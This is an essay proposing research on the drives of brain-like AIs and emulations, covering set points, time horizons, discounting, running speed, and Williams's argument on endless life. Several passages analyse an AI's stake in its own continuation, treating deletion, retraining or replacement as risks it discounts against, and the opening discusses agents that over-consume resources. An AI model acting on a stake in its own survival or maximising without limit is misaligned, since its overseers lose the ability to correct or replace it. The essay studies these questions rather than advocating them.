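Researchers could repeat the BioBlue tests on current language models without awarding a point for each unit consumed. In half the runs, they could replace the history of earlier answers with a short statement of the current levels. If the runaway consumption occurred only when the model could see its earlier answers, self-imitation would be the likely cause. If it occurred in both conditions, the model would seem to have a more general tendency to maximise. Researchers could also tell ten copies of a model that they need 100 units between them, and see whether each takes 10 or 100.

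Agents trained from scratch would test the drive itself better. Researchers could train one agent with a set point, copy it, and give some groups of copies separate counters and others a shared one. They would measure each group's total consumption, then restore copies from a hungry state and see whether they checked the world before consuming more. They could also let satisfied agents spend unlimited time checking and guarding their supplies, while gradually reducing the penalty for effort. Agents that still rested when the penalty was almost zero would be stopping because they had enough, while any that never rested would previously have stopped only to avoid effort.

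Researchers could use an emulation to learn which human wants depend on the body's state. They could hold its simulated blood sugar, water and temperature at their set points for months. Its hunger and thirst should disappear, and the researchers could measure whether it also worked less hard for money or praise.

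## Lifespan, running speed and the value of time

An emulation that was never hungry or thirsty would still remember growing up expecting to die at about eighty. People plan around that expectation. They train for careers early, worry about waiting too long to have children, and in old age see less of acquaintances and more of their families. If these habits depend on how much time people think they have left, an AI that doesn't age should develop different ones. If evolution built them in, the AI might keep them even though its situation gave it no reason to.

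### Choosing company when time is short

The psychologist Laura Carstensen has argued that old people's social lives narrow largely by choice. According to her socioemotional selectivity theory, the cause is how much time people expect to have left rather than their age. People who expect a long future want to explore, so they seek out strangers and new information, while those who expect a short one prefer whatever matters to them emotionally now, usually the people they already love.

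Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, tested this by asking younger and older people in the United States and Hong Kong which companions they would prefer. In both places, only the older people favoured familiar companions. Their preference disappeared when they imagined having a much longer future, and the younger people also preferred familiar companions when they imagined that their time was limited.

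Researchers also studied a real ending, Hong Kong's handover to China in 1997. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar companions. Two months before, younger people did too, but a year afterwards only older people did. The handover didn't shorten anyone's life, so the cue seems to be a belief that something is ending rather than a sign of bodily decline. An AI could acquire that belief more easily than it could detect a physical cue such as a baby's smell.

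Asking people to imagine a longer life may reveal only what they think they would want, but the effect isn't limited to choosing companions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bring the Family Address* describes an experiment in which older and younger people preferred different advertisements. When the experimenters asked them to imagine that a medical advance would give them 20 more years than they had expected, the age differences disappeared.

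The pandemic allowed a larger test. In *COVID-19 reduced age differences in social motivation*, Jiang and Carstensen (2023) asked four separate groups of Americans to imagine they had half an hour free for an online chat. They could choose to talk with an immediate family member they hadn't recently seen, a recent acquaintance they seemed to have much in common with, or the author of a book they had read. The table gives the percentage who chose the relative.

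| Survey | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 (254 people) | 66% | 71% | 77% |
| May 2020 (577 people) | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| March 2021 (527 people) | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| June 2021 (490 people) | 51% | 63% | 71% |

The age groups differed significantly only in 2021, after vaccines had arrived. But the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 11 points in April 2020 and 15 in March 2021, and the later survey had twice as many people, so it could detect a gap that the earlier one might have missed. Jiang and Carstensen's conclusion that young people's preferences were indistinguishable from those of their elders at the peak of the pandemic is therefore too strong. With the surveys pooled, the gap grew from about 8 points to about 18, as the theory predicts. But in the spring of 2020 many people also couldn't visit their relatives, and may simply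 have missed them.

The theory explains happiness less well. Carstensen expected a shorter horizon to make people feel better, because they would spend their time on what mattered to them. *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (Chu and Carstensen, 2022) acknowledges that several studies have found no such benefit, and that in some a shorter horizon predicted worse well-being. *Appreciation of Time and Emotional Well-Being in Adulthood* (Growney, Matteson and Carstensen, 2025) suggests that well-being depends instead on how much people appreciate the time they have left. In its sample of 406 adults, appreciation increased with age and helped account for the link between age and the outcomes measured. A survey taken at one time can't show that appreciation causes these outcomes, but the findings give a reason to doubt that a designer could make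 an AI contented just by giving it a deadline.

An ageless AI with this human tendency might always prefer new acquaintances to old friends, as young people tend to. Hanson's spurs, the copies that last about an hour, would be at the other extreme. If a spur thinks its future ends with the hour, it should want to spend that time talking to its sister, which would not help its employer. If it counts the future of the copy that carries on, its time horizon is no shorter than before. Its choice of companion would therefore be evidence of which future it regards as its own.

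### Why evolution might have made animals impatient

People also tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. In 1998 Peter Sozou explained this as a response to risk. Suppose an animal faces a constant, known risk λ that something, such as its own death, will stop it from collecting a reward. The chance that it can still collect the reward after a time t is e^(−λt), so a reward delayed by t is worth that fraction of an immediate one, and loses the same proportion of its value in every period.

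An animal seldom knows how dangerous its surroundings are. Sozou showed that if it thinks small risks are more likely than large ones, and its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with average k, averaging over all the possible risks gives a different curve:

value = reward / (1 + kt)

This curve falls steeply and then flattens out, because an animal that has survived a long wait was probably somewhere safe. It also allows preferences to reverse. Suppose a bird puts the average risk at 1 a week, and can have 10 seeds now or 15 in a week. The 15 seeds are worth only 7.5 to it now, so it takes the 10. If both are five weeks further off, the 10 seeds are worth about 1.7 and the 15 about 2.1, so it prefers to wait. Experimenters have repeatedly found that a curve of this shape fits the choices of people and animals better than a constant rate does.

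Alan Rogers had proposed a different explanation in 1994, based on inheritance. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours a mother giving something up for her daughter only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother loses. If the daughter benefits a generation later, and a generation lasts 30 years, a resource would have to double in 30 years to be worth passing on, which requires growth of ln 2 / 30, or about 2.3 per cent a year. Rogers concluded that evolution should have given people a long-run discount rate of about 2 per cent. Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes disputed his derivation in 2008, so the figure is better treated as an illustration of how descent could affect patience than as a prediction.

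An agent can also look impatient when there is no danger and it has no descendants. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, consider an agent that tries to get as much reward as possible per unit of time. For an opportunity that keeps coming round, a delayed reward is worth the following amount in immediate reward:

value = (reward − e × wait) / (1 + wait / T)

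Here T is the time the agent spends on other things between opportunities, and e is what it earns per minute during that time. Suppose an animal can wait 5 minutes for 20 berries, and between these chances it spends 10 minutes finding one berry a minute. The 20 berries are worth (20 − 5) / 1.5, or 10 immediate berries. If it found nothing in between, they would be worth about 13. So how much waiting reduces a reward's value depends on what else the agent could do, as in Kurzban's account of mental effort.

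Laboratory animals often take the smaller, earlier reward even when waiting would earn them more overall. Sutlief and colleagues think the animals give too little weight to the time they spend outside the task. An engineer who copied animal impatience exactly might copy that mistake too.

### The risks that remain without ageing

Sozou's explanation still applies to an AI that does not age, because it requires only that something might go wrong. An operator can delete an AI, a better product can make it obsolete, or its funding can run out. Retraining is also a risk, since an AI that no longer wants restored films gets nothing from the ones it was looking forward to. If a developer replaces a commercial model after a year or two, the model's working life is much shorter than human life expectancy at birth.

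Copies protect against some of these risks much better than others. Suppose ten copies run on separate machines, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing this year. The chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the company drops the product, which would end all ten at once. An AI that cared about its lineage should then discount next year's rewards by about 10 per cent, almost entirely because the company might drop the product, while one that cared only about its own run should discount them by about 14.5 per cent, because its own machine might also fail.

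Survival should make an AI more patient, because each safe year lowers its estimate of risk. Under Sozou's assumptions, an AI that initially estimates its average annual risk at k and then runs safely for s years should lower its estimate to k / (1 + ks). An initial estimate of 10 per cent would fall to 5 per cent after ten safe years. Restoring the AI from its first save would return the estimate to 10 per cent, unless the AI was shown the records of those years.

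Much less of Rogers's explanation applies to an AI that can be copied. If shared code counts as shared genes, a copy has a relatedness of 1, so passing a resource on to it loses nothing and this reason for impatience disappears. It would return in an extreme form if designers made each program by mixing the settings of two "parents" and produced a new generation every week. A resource would then have to double each week to be worth passing on, and over many generations selection might favour very impatient programs.

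An emulation would start with the same discounting as the brain it was copied from, and its impatience wouldn't adjust in this way. The calculations above describe only what selection would favour later. A brain-like AI would have whatever discount rate its designers chose. Set points of the kind Keramati and Gutkin describe require some impatience, so the designers of an AI with such set points couldn't safely choose a rate of zero, even if the AI didn't age.

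### A week that lasts nineteen years

A discount rate also depends on how time is measured, and an AI that runs faster than people could use either calendar time or its own subjective time. Byrnes roughly estimates the speed of a brain-like AI by comparing chips with neurons. A chip might switch every half a nanosecond, while he thinks, with little confidence, that most operations in a neuron are accurate to about 5 milliseconds. This makes the chip about ten million times faster. He then assumes that engineers are 10,000 times worse than the brain at doing many things in parallel, which still leaves the AI running at 1,000 times human speed. He says the true figure could be much lower, or even higher. Hanson's typical emulation also runs at about 1,000 times human speed.

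At that speed, a calendar week contains 7,000 subjective days, or about 19 years. Suppose an AI discounts rewards by 5 per cent a year, and somebody promises it a reward a week from now. The reward keeps 0.95^19.2 of its value, or about 37 per cent, if the AI discounts by subjective time, and about 99.9 per cent if it discounts by calendar time. Since Byrnes's estimate is so uncertain, the table includes other speeds.

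| Speed compared with a person | Subjective time in a week | Value left, by subjective time | Value left, by the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 week | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 times | 1.9 years | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 times | 19 years | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 times | 192 years | 0.005% | 99.9% |

An emulation's drives would probably run on subjective time, because they come from simulated cells that all speed up together. At 1,000 times human speed, its body clock would complete a daily cycle about every 86 seconds. The emulation could still learn the date and reason about it, much as a person can know that a pension matters without feeling any urge to save.

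If Sozou is right about the function of impatience, the answer is different, and discounting should follow whichever measure of time the risks depend on. Bankruptcies and power cuts happen at some rate per calendar year, however fast the AI thinks. If the annual risk is 5 per cent, a subjective year at 1,000 times human speed carries a risk of only about 0.005 per cent. An emulation that discounted each subjective year at a human rate would therefore be about a thousand times too impatient. Other risks, such as an error that corrupts its memory, might grow with the amount of computing it does, and discounting for those should follow subjective time.

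The designers of a brain-like AI would usually specify its discount rate per step of the program. If they tested the AI at human speed and then moved it to hardware a thousand times faster, they would make it less patient without changing its code. It would now discount events a week away as heavily as it had discounted events twenty years away.

The AI could avoid a boring wait by pausing. If it discounts by subjective time, it would be too impatient while running but would not discount a reward at all for time spent paused. It might therefore agree to sleep for a century in return for a reward only 1 per cent larger. This could be a serious mistake, because the company that promised to wake it might fail in the meantime.

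Language models don't clearly have either clock. A model does no thinking between messages unless its operator runs it in the background, so for the model, a reply that arrives a month later directly follows the previous message. If someone asks it to choose between £50 today and £70 next year, it may answer as people do because it was trained on what people say, although it has nothing to spend the money on.

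### Waiting for a human reply

An AI with human social drives that ran much faster than people would have to wait for them many times a day. At 1,000 times human speed, it would wait 125 subjective days for a friend who takes three hours to answer a message, and 11 months for a friend who sleeps for eight hours. A ten-second pause in conversation would last nearly three hours.

At a discount of 5 per cent a year, praise that arrives 125 days late keeps 98 per cent of its value, so an AI that planned ahead could go on working for it. Learning from the praise would be harder, because by the time it arrives the AI will have done thousands of other things and must work out which one the friend liked. Copies running at its own speed could respond to its work straight away, which gives it one more reason to seek their approval instead.

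Byrnes's Approval Reward doesn't require a reply, since people feel pride just from imagining what a friend would think. A fast AI could go for months of its own time with only imagined approval. Its picture of the friend would stay fairly accurate, because the friend would hardly have changed. But the AI might have changed a great deal, and it would have a long time to persuade itself that the friend would approve of what it was now doing.

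Some innate cues wouldn't work at all. A baby's cry at 450 cycles per second would reach the AI at less than one cycle per subjective second, far too slow for human-like hearing to register as a sound. A footstep would last more than eight subjective minutes. If the AI had copies of human detectors for voices and ways of walking, it might live among people without those detectors ever responding.

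Byrnes suggests that engineers educate the AI by recording people and playing the recordings faster. That wouldn't work for live conversation, because people's replies can't be recorded in advance. The AI could instead slow down to human speed when talking to someone, or pause between sentences. Either would keep its friendships more like human ones, but a company that charged for the AI's work by the hour would have a reason to prevent it.

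### Williams on living for ever

An ageless AI with human drives might also live too long for its own good. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless human life would be intolerable. His example is Elina Makropulos, a woman in a play by Karel Čapek, whom an elixir has kept at age 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and cold towards everything. She refuses another dose and dies at 342.

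Williams's argument starts with categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a novel or see one's children grow up. Some other desires are conditional on being alive, such as the wish to avoid toothache if one has to go on living. Williams thought that death is bad for anyone who still has categorical desires, but that an endless future would be worth wanting only if it were recognisably one's own and suited the aims one has now.

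He argued that no endless life could meet both conditions. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen to a person of that character and mean something to her will eventually have happened, and her categorical desires will run out. If her character keeps changing so that new things interest her, it is unclear why she should want that future now, because the person enjoying it would have aims she doesn't share.

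John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures do exhaust themselves, as when someone climbs a mountain to prove they can and never wants to do it again. Others, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, stay rewarding if enough time passes between them, and an endless life could mix these in ever-changing proportions. Fischer also thought Williams held endless life to an unfair standard. People don't consider an ordinary life worthless because it has dull stretches, or think someone has become a different person because their interests have changed since they were twenty.

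This is a good answer to the claim that an endless life must be tedious. It is weaker as a prediction, since nobody has lived long enough to find out whether a favourite meal, eaten at intervals, would still please them after ten thousand years. The second part of the reply also depends on how much the person changes. A woman of seventy is much more strongly linked to herself at twenty than she would be after seventy thousand years of similar change.

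Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa questioned Williams's psychology in 2009. They distinguish situational boredom from habitual boredom. Situational boredom is a response to something specific, such as a dull lecture, and ends when that changes. Habitual boredom, which Elina has, is a lasting lack of interest in nearly everything. Repetition can explain boredom with a particular activity, but they argue that psychological research doesn't support the idea that people become habitually bored by satisfying their desires too often. Many habitually bored people have done very little. If habitual boredom comes mainly from how someone engages with the world, a long life needn't cause it.

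Williams's critics draw their evidence from people who live for less than a century. That evidence shows that Williams hasn't proved tedium is unavoidable, but it can't rule out a kind of boredom that begins only after three hundred years.

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could soon face this problem in practice, because it would reach Elina's age in about four months of calendar time. The outside world would do very little to relieve its boredom, since a daily newspaper would arrive once every 2.7 subjective years. A bored emulation might do best to slow down, so that more happened in the world during each subjective year.

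### Starting again at forty-two

Williams assumed that Elina would remember her centuries well enough to be tired of them. A program with a fixed amount of memory can't remember everything forever. With n bits it has at most 2ⁿ states, so in an endless life it would eventually have to repeat a state. It would have to overwrite old memories long before that.

An operator could speed this up by restoring Elina, now an emulation, to a save made when she was first 42. She would have the same character and categorical desires, and everything would be new to her. This seems to escape Williams's dilemma, because she neither gets bored nor turns into someone with different aims. The restored woman would resemble the original Elina much more closely than one who had changed naturally for three centuries.

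How much she loses depends on what she wants. If she loves a certain symphony, she can hear it for the first time again. If she wants to write a great novel, she may write the first half over and over, unless somebody leaves her the manuscript. If she wants to understand mathematics as deeply as she can, each restoration sets her back to what she knew at 42. Erasure preserves all these desires, but it keeps her from fulfilling the ones that depend on progress.

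If Parfit is right that the links of memory and character are what matter, restoration might also be little better than death for the 342-year-old, because it cuts nearly all the links formed in three hundred years. The older Elina may therefore have good reason to fear a restoration that the younger one has good reason to look forward to. A person who dreaded both boredom and death might agree at 42 to a schedule of erasures and want to cancel it at 300.

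Removing only selected memories would be gentler. An operator might erase the last hundred performances of the symphony and leave her friendships alone. Fischer's list of repeatable pleasures could then include many that normally fade with repetition, such as detective stories. But memories are hard to separate. If she met her husband at one of those concerts, someone would have to decide whether she should remember the evening without the music.

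### Experiments on horizon, clock and tedium

Researchers could ask emulations the pandemic survey's question, varying how long the current run would last and whether a copy would continue afterwards. If emulations facing a short run chose a relative even when a copy would continue, each would be treating its own run as its future. If they did so only when no copy would continue, they would be counting the copies' future as their own. Researchers could ask language models the same question today, but a model trained on text about Carstensen's work might simply reproduce her results.

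To find out which clock a drive depends on, researchers could change an emulation's speed without telling it and offer it a small reward tonight or a larger one next week. If it chose the small reward more often when running faster, it would be discounting by subjective time. If its choices then changed a lot when researchers showed it a calendar, that would mean the learned concept of a date can override the innate clock.

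The evolutionary explanations are easier to test because the tests would need only simple simulated agents. Researchers could let populations evolve under constant or unpredictable risks, with offspring that inherit either half or all of a parent's settings. If Sozou is right, unpredictable risks will produce the flattening curve. If Rogers is right, agents that inherit all of a parent's settings will be more patient, and finding that they aren't would support his critics.

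Testing Williams's claim would require running emulations for several hundred subjective years, which might take only months. Some emulations would keep all their memories, some would forget as people do, and some would have selected memories erased. Every ten subjective years, researchers would ask each one whether it wanted to go on. If Bortolotti and Nagasawa are right, those that lost interest should mostly be the ones that were prone to boredom at the start, whatever they remembered. If Williams is right, the emulations with full memories and unchanging characters should all lose interest eventually. The researchers would have to let any emulation stop if it wanted to, and couldn't restore an unwilling one to an earlier save just because its younger self had agreed to take part.
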